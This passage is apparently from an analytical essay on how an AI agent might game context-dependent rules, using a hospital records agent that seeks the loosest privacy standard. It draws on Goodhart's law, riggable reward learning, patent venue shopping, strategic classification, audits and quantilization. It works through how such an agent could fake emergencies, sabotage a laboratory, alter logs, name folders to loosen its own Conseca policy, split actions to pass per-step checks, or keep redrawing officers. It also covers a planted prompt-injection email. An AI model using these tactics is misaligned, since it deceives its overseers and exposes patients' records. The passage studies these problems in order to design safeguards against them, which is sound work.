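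In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Height can be a proxy for athletic ability, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. In the hospital's case, suppose that opening n files in one emergency brings a benefit of 4n and a privacy cost of n + n²/1000. The cost includes n²/1000 because someone with many files can match them against one another. With ten files that term is only 0.1, so the hospital could easily overlook it when setting the standard. Above 3,000 files, the cost exceeds the benefit. The emergency may be real and independent, but it is far larger than those the hospital had in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure model insufficiency.

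Causal Goodhart happens when somebody changes the proxy without affecting the goal, as when a person takes up basketball to grow taller. Suppose a well-meaning manager notices that patients get treated sooner when staff open their files under the emergency standard, and tells staff to declare an emergency for everyone. Ambulance crews and triage nurses were responsible for the faster treatment, so the other patients wait as long as before. Garrabrant's test for this type is whether the problem disappears when one selects cases where the proxy is already high. Of the past declarations the manager could select from the honest staff's log, 96 percent are real emergencies, compared with 5 percent when the manager creates declarations for everyone.

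Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with a different goal makes the proxy serve that goal instead. The records agent lies about its purpose the way basketball hopefuls lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The breeders delivered real dead cobras, as an agent that sabotages a laboratory creates a real emergency.

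The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both points are fair when the proxy is a context. Lying about an emergency and creating one are both adversarial, but checking the facts exposes only the lie. In the regressional case, somebody set the standard too low before any agent went looking for it, so no regularity has collapsed.

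### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. An agent that maximizes a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy overstates how well the goal is met. Even an agent that means no harm and is only trying to finish its work quickly will be drawn to the hospital's most carelessly written context, because it can work fastest there.

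A single flaw in a proxy can be enough to make choosing its highest value fail. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of Garrabrant's taxonomy, gives an example in which the proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000. The goal equals the proxy, except that the goal is 0 when the proxy is 1,000. The two are almost perfectly correlated, so someone who picked a number at random would rarely notice a problem, but someone who picked the highest proxy would get a goal value of 0.

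Having the agent treat the written rule as an imperfect estimate of what people want, and keep learning, may not solve the problem. Yudkowsky argues that what the agent learns depends on how its designers define what it should estimate. Learning brings its estimate closer to that formal definition, which may still differ from what people want. Suppose the hospital defines an emergency as any moment when a bedside alarm is sounding. As the agent learns, it makes fewer mistakes about which alarms are sounding, and it may learn that a loose sensor can set one off beside a healthy patient. Under the hospital's definition, that false alarm is still an emergency.

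Limiting the emergency standard to cases that the hospital's software recognises as safe has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky argues that an optimizer will seek out any flaw in the rule for recognising safe cases. Suppose the software independently catches each bad context with a probability of 99 percent. An agent that wanders into one bad context has a 1 percent chance of getting past the software. An agent that can try 100 has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that passes, and with 1,000 it is almost certain to. The hospital could make the software strict enough to block every bad context, but it might then also block real emergencies. Yudkowsky expects that people would respond by exempting some cases that seemed safe, and the definition of those cases could have flaws too.

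This is a good reason not to judge a safeguard by its average accuracy, but it doesn't prove that every safeguard fails. The agent must be able to reach a flaw and either recognise it or stumble on it. With only three attempts, it has about a 3 percent chance of getting past the software. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the curse, and describes a case where optimizing a proxy works well.

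### When the loosest context is nearly right

When the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and follow a joint bell curve, someone who picks the highest proxy gets less of the goal than the proxy suggests, but probably still gets a lot. The same pattern appeared in the 100 contexts with errors in their written standards. The context with the lowest written standard deserved a low one, but on average the standard it deserved was only about half as far below the mean as the written one.

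El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends heavily on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be high where the goal is low. If both follow bell curves and a is greater than b, then at high values of the proxy the average goal rises by about

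(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

for each additional point of the proxy. When the errors are unrelated to the goal, c is zero and this becomes a/(a + b), the same fraction as the reliability λ. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. Among extreme cases, the proxy becomes almost useless for telling which is better, but the average goal keeps rising.

The condition that a is greater than b matters because without it the formula can give a negative value. Suppose the looseness that contexts deserve has a standard deviation of 10, the errors have one of 20, and the correlation between them is −0.75. This could happen if people lobbied hardest for exceptions covering the most sensitive records, because those are the most valuable. Then a = 100, b = 400 and c = −150, and the formula gives −0.25. For each additional point of looseness in the written standard, the context deserves a quarter of a point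 less looseness on average.

Very large errors can also reverse the result. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, such errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low, so the average goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. A hospital might have errors of this sort. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a standard would be 60 points too low about once in a billion times. But a clerk who leaves a number blank, which the software reads as zero, could easily cause such an error once in a thousand times. An agent that can reach 1,000 contexts would then have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

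An agent's choice of context can be benign when the agent moves its work there. Suppose the hospital wants to test a scheduling tool and lets the agent choose a clinic. The agent picks the clinic with the loosest standard and uses only that clinic's files. If clinics set loose standards mainly because their records are less sensitive, and make only modest errors in setting them, that clinic's patients get roughly the protection they should.

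If the agent instead labels a psychiatric file as an eye clinic's, the written standard becomes looser, but the file needs as much protection as before. Even a strong correlation across clinics doesn't protect that patient. In the case of the sabotaged laboratory, the situation does change to match the label, and 20 may be the right standard for the new situation. But neither U nor V includes the 10 units that each patient lost when the system failed.

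## Taking the choice of context away from the agent

Lying about an emergency, causing one, and taking a request to the most lenient privacy officer all depend on the agent having some control over which standard applies. The hospital could try to remove that control without changing its standards.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) come closest to a formal treatment in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, although they write about goals rather than standards. They study an agent that has to learn its goal while pursuing it. Designers may want such an agent because goals are hard to write down correctly, and an agent that learns from people's feedback can correct early mistakes. But if one possible goal is easier to achieve than another, the agent has a reason to make sure it learns the easier one.

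### A child who asks one parent

In the main example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, so the child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". There are four possible worlds, because each parent might give either answer. The child knows how likely each world is, and these probabilities determine how much control the child has.

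Suppose first that the parents always agree, and that they are equally likely to favour banking or medicine. Asking either parent then just tells the child which world it is in. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this uninfluenceable. Let h be the history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed, and let ω be a possible world. A process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(goal | ω), which depend only on the world, such that for every history

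P(goal | h) = Σ P(goal | ω) P(ω | h),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. The agent's acts can change P(ω | h), its opinion about which world it is in, but they can't change which goal belongs to which world.

Now suppose that all four worlds are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the child can't steer the result towards banking. Armstrong and colleagues call a process unriggable if the expected goal is the same whatever policy the agent follows, both at the start and at every later point. (A policy is a plan for choosing acts. A goal here is a function that gives every outcome a number, so goals can have an average.)

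This process is unriggable, but the child still influences it. If the right career were a fact about the world, there would be one right career in a world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". But a child who asks only the mother becomes certain that banking is right, and a child who asks only the father becomes equally certain about medicine, so both careers would have to be right in that world. Since they can't both be, the right career depends partly on whom the child asks.

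Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can now pick the goal by picking the parent, so the process is riggable. The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses one point under either goal, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward under every possible goal. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice if its goals were replaced with suitable others.

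The same example applies to standards if two privacy officers replace the parents and standards of 20 and 80 replace the answers. Unlike the child, the records agent wants the same thing whatever the answer, and only its permissions change. A standard is uninfluenceable if it depends only on facts outside the agent's control, and unriggable if no policy can change its expected value. When the agent knows that one officer applies 20 and the other 80, the expected standard depends on whom it asks, so the agent effectively faces 20, even if both officers are honest and ignore what it wants.

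### A fixed average is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example in which an unriggable process is still unsafe. If a coin lands heads, an agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap.

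The same thing can happen with standards. Suppose a coin toss each morning determines whether the records agent works on psychiatric files, with a standard of 80, or eye-clinic files, with a standard of 20. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two standards. The expected standard is 50 either way. Eye files reveal little, so the agent's preferred way of handling them scores 85, while its preferred way of handling psychiatric files scores 20. The original standards force the agent to give psychiatric files 60 more points of protection than it would choose to. If it swaps them, psychiatric patients lose those 60 points, because the agent's preferred way of handling each type of file now meets the standard.

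Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The chess example shows that the converse is false, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial version of it. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goal after every history. An agent that maximizes expected reward has the same best policy under both.

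The construction assigns each world a blend of the banking and medical goals. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the blend for the world where both say "banker" is one and a half times the banking goal minus half the medical goal. If both say "doctor", the weights are reversed, and if they disagree, the blend is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father agrees, and the two possible blends average to exactly the banking goal.

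This equivalence is much less useful for standards. If we replace banking with 20 and medicine with 80, the blended standards are −10 if both officers are lenient, 50 if they disagree and 110 if both are strict. The hospital's scale doesn't include −10 or 110. More importantly, an act is permitted only if its score reaches the standard, and the average standard doesn't determine how often that happens. An act that scores 50 has an even chance of passing with either officer, but it would pass three times out of four under the blended standards. Two rules can therefore have the same average standard and still permit different acts.

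### The standard that would have applied

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, and it properly obeys, it can't influence that goal. If we tell it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself. But if we tell it to pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour had we never turned it on, it again can't influence the goal. It can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

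More generally, the designer picks a default policy and asks, for each possible world, what goal the agent would have learned by following it:

P(goal | ω) = Σ P(h | default, ω) P(goal | h),

where the sum runs over histories. Whatever that calculation gives is the right goal in that world, regardless of what the agent actually does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small grid where a simulated agent can ask its parents about its career. Money (worth 10 to a banker) is one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary learner adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and weights the two careers equally if it asks neither. For the counterfactual learner, the default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the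 right career is the one she would name. The table gives each learner's average reward, judged by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
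| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say, but banking doesn't become its goal until it hears her say so, so it wastes four steps visiting her. When both parents favour medicine, it avoids asking, because an answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. It still gives banking half weight, so it calculates its reward as 4.9.

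The comparison somewhat favours the counterfactual learner, because the default policy also defines which career is right. If the default had been to visit the father, the ordinary learner would have been right to ask him in the third case. The experiment shows the harm an agent's influence can do once somebody has chosen a default, but it doesn't help anyone choose that default.

In the hospital example, an obvious default is to assume the agent was never there. When an ambulance brings in an unconscious patient, the emergency would have happened anyway, so the emergency standard of 20 applies. When the agent merely declares an emergency, there would have been no emergency without the agent, so the research standard of 80 still applies. This is more flexible than fixing every purpose in advance, because the standard can still change with events the agent didn't cause.

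The sabotaged laboratory is a harder case. It would have kept working without the agent, so the counterfactual standard is 80, and the agent may not send the complete files to the outside laboratory. But the patients still need their results, and withholding the files would harm them further. The hospital could let a doctor who had no part in the failure send the files under the emergency standard. That would help the patients, but the outside laboratory would then have the files, as the agent wanted. Giving the agent a standard it can't influence therefore won't remove its reason for sabotage if it can get the same result through people whose standards it can still influence.

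Somebody also has to work out what would have happened. The agent can't change that fact, but if it maintains the system logs, it may be able to change what the hospital believes about it.

### Deciding early, deciding elsewhere and drawing lots

Simpler arrangements avoid counterfactuals. The hospital could fix the purpose before the agent acts, for instance by attaching it to a file when a patient books an appointment, but this fails when circumstances change after the booking. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty. They expect almost any process to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even when the context is fixed in advance, the agent still has some choice if it controls when it acts. If the emergency standard applied to the whole hospital every Saturday night, the agent could save its requests for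 then.

Someone else could set the context as events unfold, as a dispatcher does for an ambulance driver. The context can then change when something unexpected happens, but the agent must not be able to choose who sets it or control what that person is told.

The hospital could also draw the judge at random. With three privacy officers whose standards are 75, 60 and 35, a fair draw gives an average standard of about 56.7, and no policy the agent follows can change that average as long as it has to accept the result. A draw is practical because nobody needs to know which officer is right. However, it doesn't make the officers any better, and a third of requests will still go to the one who applies 35.

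The protection disappears if the agent can withdraw a request and draw another officer. Suppose it submits an act with score q(a), withdraws if the officer refuses, and repeats this up to k times. At least one officer approves exactly when q(a) meets the lowest of the k randomly drawn standards, so the agent again faces a minimum.

| Draws allowed, k | Chance of drawing the officer who applies 35 | Lowest standard drawn, on average |
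|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 56.7 |
| 2 | 56% | 47.8 |
| 3 | 70% | 43.0 |
| 5 | 87% | 38.4 |
| 10 | 98% | 35.4 |

The table assumes each draw is independent. If the hospital never sent a request to the same officer twice, the agent would always reach the most lenient one by the third draw.

If an agent can withdraw a request and draw again, ten random draws from departments that make independent errors lower the standard as much, on average, as a free choice among ten departments, by the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse. The option to withdraw also makes the process riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because an agent that rejects strict officers faces a lower expected standard than one that accepts whoever it gets. To prevent this, the hospital would have to send a resubmitted request back to the same officer, and recognise the request even if the agent had changed a few words.

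### Patent plaintiffs and their judges

American patent plaintiffs have often been able to choose their court and sometimes their judge. The law is nominally the same in every federal court, but judges run their cases differently. Krois reports in *The Evolution of Patent Venue in the Aftermath of TC Heartland* that about half of all patent suits in 2015 went to the Eastern District of Texas, which patent lawyers widely regard as friendly to patent owners.

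In May 2017, the Supreme Court narrowed plaintiffs' choice of court. It held in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* that, for patent suits, a domestic company "resides" only in its state of incorporation. A plaintiff could still sue elsewhere, but only where the defendant had allegedly infringed the patent and had an established place of business. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Litigation Shows Shift Towards Delaware, Decrease in High-Volume Plaintiff Filings* (2018), the Eastern District of Texas's share of new patent suits fell from 36 percent in the year before the decision to 13 percent in the year after. The share filed in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, rose from 12 to 23 percent. The legal analytics firm Lex Machina found nearly the same shift when it compared the 180 days before and after the decision.

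Not every suit moved to another court. High-volume plaintiffs filed 1,296 cases in the year after the decision, down from 1,902 the year before, according to Lex Machina. Some of them may have thought a suit worthwhile only in their preferred court, though the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

The decision tied the choice of court to facts about the defendant, which a plaintiff can't change. This makes the rule close to uninfluenceable for the plaintiff, although a defendant can choose where to incorporate and open offices. But many large companies have offices in several districts, so plaintiffs suing them could still choose among several courts.

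One was the Western District of Texas. Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became a judge there in 2018 and openly sought patent cases. He was the only district judge in the city of Waco, so anyone who filed there was sure to get him. The district received 3 percent of the country's patent cases in 2018 and 24 percent in 2021, when Albright alone handled 23 percent, according to the law firm Goodwin (2022).

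On July 25, 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that patent cases filed in Waco go at random to one of twelve judges, including Albright. Goodwin (2023) points out that a fully random draw would have given each judge about 8 percent of them. Lex Machina found that Albright still received half of the district's patent cases in the remaining months of 2022, down from 95 percent earlier in the year.

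Much of the excess probably came from related cases. RPX's *Patent Plaintiffs Will Now Have to Work Harder* (2024) explains that new cases with the same patents and parties as an earlier case had gone to the judge who had the earlier one. A plaintiff with an old case before Albright could therefore avoid random assignment. In May 2024, the Western District of Texas' *Order Assigning the Business of the Court* (2024) renewed random assignment and required anyone seeking to consolidate related cases to file a motion justifying it.

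At first, few plaintiffs seemed to leave. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* (2023) reports that the district's average monthly filings fell from 82 in the first half of 2022 to 64 between August and December, and no other major court saw a matching increase. But by August 2024 the Western District's filings had halved to slightly more than 400 a year. Filings in the Eastern District had more than doubled to over 900, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Patent Pendulum Swings Back From West to Eastern District* (2024). Most of those went to Judge Rodney Gilstrap in Marshall, where an order assigned him 90 percent of civil cases. One lawyer told Bloomberg Law that plaintiffs wanted consistency rather than the Western District's "roulette wheel".

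In 2025 the Eastern District received 27.7 percent of the country's patent cases, the Western District 11.5 percent and Delaware 11.4 percent, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*.

Plaintiffs also found another judge within the Western District. The random draw covered only cases filed in Waco, and David Counts was the only district judge in the Midland-Odessa division. A week after the 2022 order took effect, Counts adopted patent procedures based largely on Albright's. RPX's *West Texas Judge Climbs the Rankings Using Judge Albright’s Playbook* (2025) reports that by early 2025 Counts had 6 percent of the nation's new patent cases, second only to Gilstrap, while Albright had 2 percent. Plaintiffs could still choose Counts by filing in Midland-Odessa in May 2026. *Texas court order reshapes patent venue strategy after Albright pullback* (Scherer, 2026) describes a new assignment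 order that leaves this option to plaintiffs who want to be certain of their judge.

The 2022 order randomised the choice of judge in Waco but left plaintiffs free to choose another division. They had little need to withdraw a Waco case and refile it for another draw when they could be nearly certain of their judge in Marshall or Midland. In terms of the proof, the order removed one context from R, and plaintiffs went to the best of those that remained. Drawing judges at random therefore works only if the draw covers every judge the agent can reach.

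The filings don't prove that Albright or Gilstrap applied looser standards to plaintiffs. The lawyers Bloomberg Law interviewed talked mainly about certainty, and Albright was also known for speed. Delaware's chief judge also began requiring parties to disclose who was funding their lawsuits in April 2022, which may have discouraged plaintiffs from moving there. But many plaintiffs seem to have looked for another guaranteed judge, whatever their reasons for wanting one.

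### Permissions from trusted context

Software designers can separate the choice of context from the agent more completely than a court can. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system for AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every task such an agent might get, so Conseca generates one for each task.

When the user gives the agent a task, Conseca passes it to a language model separate from the one that plans the agent's actions. That model also receives some trusted context, such as the date, the user's name and known email addresses, but not the contents of emails or files, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. It then writes a policy for the task, with reasons that a person can check. If the user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might let the agent send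 messages only from her account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It would forbid deleting anything. An ordinary program, which doesn't follow instructions in emails, then checks each action against the policy.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that allowed no changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and used invented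 mailboxes, but it suggests that an agent's permissions can depend on the purpose of its task without letting an outsider choose that purpose.

In the threat model, the agent is benevolent but may make mistakes. The adversary is an outsider who can change part of the context, for instance by sending a malicious email. Tsai and Bagdasarian don't consider an agent that arranges its circumstances to get a looser policy, as the records agent does.

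In the prototype, the agent could change some of the trusted context used to write its policy. That context includes the names of files and folders and the categories of the user's emails, because outsiders can't easily change them. But the agent's tools let it create folders and categorise messages. During one task it could create a folder called "Approved for external sharing", and the model that writes the policy for the next task would treat that name as trusted.

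Conseca also checks each action separately, so the agent might divide its work into steps that each pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of flooding an inbox one email at a time. And if an agent could delegate part of its task to another agent as a new request, it would write the text that determines the other agent's permissions.

A developer could stop the agent from using folder names to shape the context by showing the policy model only names that existed before the agent first ran, or that the user has created since. Unless the agent could persuade the user to create a folder for it, it would then be unable to influence this part of the context, much as it can't influence the envelope from an hour ago.

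## Making changes of context costly and limiting the search

An agent that can reach every context may still face an obstacle each time it changes context. The hospital could leave the purpose field open but require a long form, impose a delay or deduct from the agent's budget for each change. The proof that the agent ends up under the loosest standard assumed there were no such obstacles.

### What a move has to cost

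Let k(c) be the agent's cost of moving to context c, and let λ be what it gains from each point of standard it avoids. (This λ has nothing to do with the reliability that shared its symbol in the discussion of the optimizer's curse.) Suppose again that the agent has an act at every score, so in context c it picks one that scores exactly s(c). Its payoff is then

λ(100 − s(c)) − k(c).

The term 100λ is the same in every context, so the agent does best where λs(c) + k(c) is lowest. Dividing by λ, it picks the context with the lowest

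s(c) + k(c)/λ.

The records agent starts in research, where k is zero. Suppose reaching routine service costs 30 and reaching the emergency context costs 70.

| λ | Research: 80 | Routine: 60 + 30/λ | Emergency: 20 + 70/λ | Agent's choice | Lowest emergency standard that wouldn't tempt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 90 | Research | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 | 55 | Emergency | 45 |
| 10 | 80 | 63 | 27 | Emergency | 73 |

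The emergency context beats research when 60λ exceeds 70, or when λ exceeds 7/6. Routine service beats research only when λ exceeds 3/2, and by then the emergency context beats both. The agent therefore stays at 80 while λ is below 7/6 and then jumps straight to 20, so a hospital that expected it to move through routine service first would get no warning.

More generally, let k(c, c′) be the cost of moving from c to c′. An agent in c has no reason to move when λ(s(c) − s(c′)) is at most k(c, c′), or

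s(c) − s(c′) ≤ k(c, c′)/λ.

So a gap between two standards survives only if it is no larger than the cost of moving between them divided by λ. When λ is 2, the emergency standard must be at least 45 and the routine standard at least 65, or the agent will move to one of those contexts. When λ is 10, the minimums rise to 73 and 77. A doctor with an unconscious patient would then have to protect the file almost as strictly as a researcher, and the hospital would lose most of the flexibility it wanted. To keep the emergency standard at 20 when λ is 10, the hospital would have to raise the cost of reaching that context from 70 to 600.

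A fixed penalty for changing context therefore fails as the stakes grow. It may also stop the wrong requests, since it deters the agent only when the agent has little to gain. If the most useful files are also the most sensitive, the penalty prevents minor abuses but not serious ones.

The agent can also look for ways to lower the cost of switching. If one emergency declaration covers 50 files, the agent incurs the cost of 70 once and gains 60λ on each file, so it benefits from declaring an emergency once λ exceeds about 0.02. If upgrading a routine request to an emergency costs 10, the agent can reach the emergency context through routine service for a total of 40, and it leaves research when λ exceeds 2/3. The k in the condition therefore has to be the cost of the lowest-cost route, whatever the official cost is.

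However high the price, an act that scores 20 is still permissible for any agent willing to pay.

### Cut-offs that people pay to cross

In computer science, strategic classification is a similar problem in which people pay to change how a rule classifies them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to use the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody will read.

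In their model, a designer publishes a rule and applicants then decide whether to change their features. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection is worth −1, so an applicant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. A designer who knows the costs can move the cut-off to allow for these changes. If parents will buy up to 40 books to get a child admitted, a school that wants homes with 100 books should ask for 140. Similarly, the hospital could demand more evidence of an emergency than it would otherwise need.

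Honest people have to meet the higher bar too. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, imagine scores from 1 to 100, where everyone with at least 50 is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and each extra point costs 1/3. If the cut-off is 50, unqualified people with scores of 48 and 49 will raise their scores to reach it. If it is 52, a person with 49 won't bother, because reaching it would cost 1, which is all that acceptance is worth. The rule now accepts exactly the right people, but those with 50 and 51 have to incur costs of 2/3 and 1/3 for an acceptance they already deserved. If each point costs some people 1 instead of 1/3, those of them with 50 or 51 will stay where they are, and the rule will reject them even though they are qualified.

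Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this is a general problem. They define a rule's social burden as the average cost to qualified people of reaching the cut-off. For a broad class of costs, any cut-off more accurate than the one a designer would choose if nobody gamed the rule also imposes a higher social burden. If changing features costs one group more than another, raising the cut-off also widens the gap between their burdens.

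Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the cut-off therefore increased the extra burden on creditworthy black borrowers, whatever price the researchers assumed for raising a score by one point. Because these prices are assumed, the exercise is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

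Some deserving people also drop out altogether. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) considers programmes that should admit everyone they would benefit, such as a subsidised scheme for building credit. Applicants can raise their predicted benefit without changing their real one, for instance by becoming an authorised user of someone else's credit card. Suppose members of one group can raise their scores by up to 0.90, and members of another by only 0.35. Because of the first group, a common cut-off has to be 0.90 to keep out everyone the programme would harm. Members of the second group then need an honest score of at least 0.55, so those who would gain less than that get nothing.

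But ignoring the gaming can be worse. In Bong's simulation of three groups, an uncorrected cut-off achieved a total benefit of 0.163, out of a possible total of about 0.298. The common safe cut-off achieved 0.283 and reduced the worst-affected group's loss from 0.168 to 0.073. Separate cut-offs for each group did best, at 0.297, though Bong warns that they may face legal restrictions. The hospital may be in a better position than a lender because it knows which requests come from the agent. It could therefore charge the agent 600 to declare an emergency and charge doctors nothing.

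Braverman and Garg suggest making acceptance gradual instead. In their example, a designer could accept a third of people with a score of 49, two thirds of those with 50, and everyone with 51 or more. An extra point costs a third and raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third, so nobody gains by raising their score. Suppose one person has each score. The cut-off of 52 makes no mistakes but costs qualified people 1 in total. The gradual rule makes two thirds of a mistake on average and costs them nothing. If a mistake is as bad as a cost of 1, the gradual rule does better.

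The most efficient rule provably always leaves people with no reason to change their features, as long as moving to a worse feature is free and an indirect route never costs less than a direct one. The requirement that people have no reason to change is much the same as the condition for a gap to survive, with chances of acceptance in place of standards.

But a gradual rule is hard to stick to. Once nobody is gaming it, the designer could improve accuracy by switching to a sharp cut-off at 50, and people would start gaming again. A hospital that raised its emergency standard to 45 and had a quiet year might conclude that it could safely go back to 20.

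The costs can also change. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, criticise earlier models for treating costs as fixed, when today's decisions affect what gaming costs tomorrow. The records agent might spend 70 on its first emergency form and save the wording that worked. If the next form costs 7, the agent will leave research whenever λ exceeds about 0.12.

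### Charging for false claims

Placing a burden on every declaration of context also affects a doctor who truthfully reports that a patient is dying, and if the burden is a delay, the patient suffers for it. An audit can place most of the burden on false declarations.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to strategic classification. In its example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, who can qualify by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6 or by inventing assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught cheating loses the loan and pays a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. If the lender detects 5 percent of fakes, the expected cost of inventing assets rises by 0.1 to 0.3, which is still less than the cost of the credential. At 40 percent, it rises by 0.8 to 1, so the applicant earns the credential. Audits deter cheating when the chance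 of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught at least matches the advantage of cheating over the best honest alternative.

The hospital's problem is harder because nobody can take back a disclosure, so the agent keeps its gain of 60λ even if an auditor catches it. Let d be the chance of detection and F the fine. A false emergency isn't worthwhile if

k + dF ≥ 60λ.

With k at 70 and a fixed fine of 1,000, the hospital must detect 53 percent of false declarations to deter them when λ is 10. When λ is 20, the agent gains 1,200 and loses at most 1,070, so even certain detection isn't enough. If the fine is instead ten times the agent's gain, detecting 10 percent is enough at any λ, because the fine grows with the gain.

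Penalties are usually limited in size. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cap them in their model because the law and people's limited means do so in practice. A hospital can probably do no more to a records agent than switch it off, and an agent about to finish its task might lose little from that.

Audits also lead to false accusations, so Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best amount of auditing is the least that deters cheating. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. The planner's choice seems right for a hospital, where fear of a ruinous penalty could make a doctor hesitate in a real emergency.

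An audit that only checked whether the emergency was real would still miss the sabotaged laboratory.

### Sampling from ordinary choices

A designer could limit how hard the agent searches for a loose context instead of penalizing the agent for choosing one. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in a 2016 paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. Her "quantilizer" starts with an ordinary distribution of choices, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the choices by its own goal, keeps the top fraction p of the distribution, and draws one at random, with the same relative probabilities as before. When p is 1, it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as p approaches zero, it becomes an optimizer confined to choices that people sometimes make.

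The choices the agent keeps have a total probability of p, so each probability must be multiplied by 1/p for them to add up to 1. No choice can therefore become more than 1/p times as likely as it ordinarily is. Carey (2019) proves this formally in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If emergencies make up 1 percent of ordinary contexts and p is 0.1, the agent chooses an emergency at most 10 percent of the time.

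The records agent would reach that limit because it ranks the emergency standard highest, so the 1 percent of ordinary choices that are emergencies all fall in its top tenth. Suppose another 29 percent of ordinary choices are routine service, 70 percent are research, and each act just meets its standard. Ordinary staff then give patients an average of 73.6 points of protection. The quantilizer picks an emergency 10 percent of the time and routine service the other 90 percent, which gives an average of 56. An optimizer that can change contexts freely gives 20.

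*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is probably safe, even though nobody has checked each apple, but it could still be the rotten one. Similarly, the quantilizer can still draw the emergency context, and whenever it does, an act that scores 20 passes as before. The effective standard is therefore still 20, and only an absolute minimum would rule that act out.

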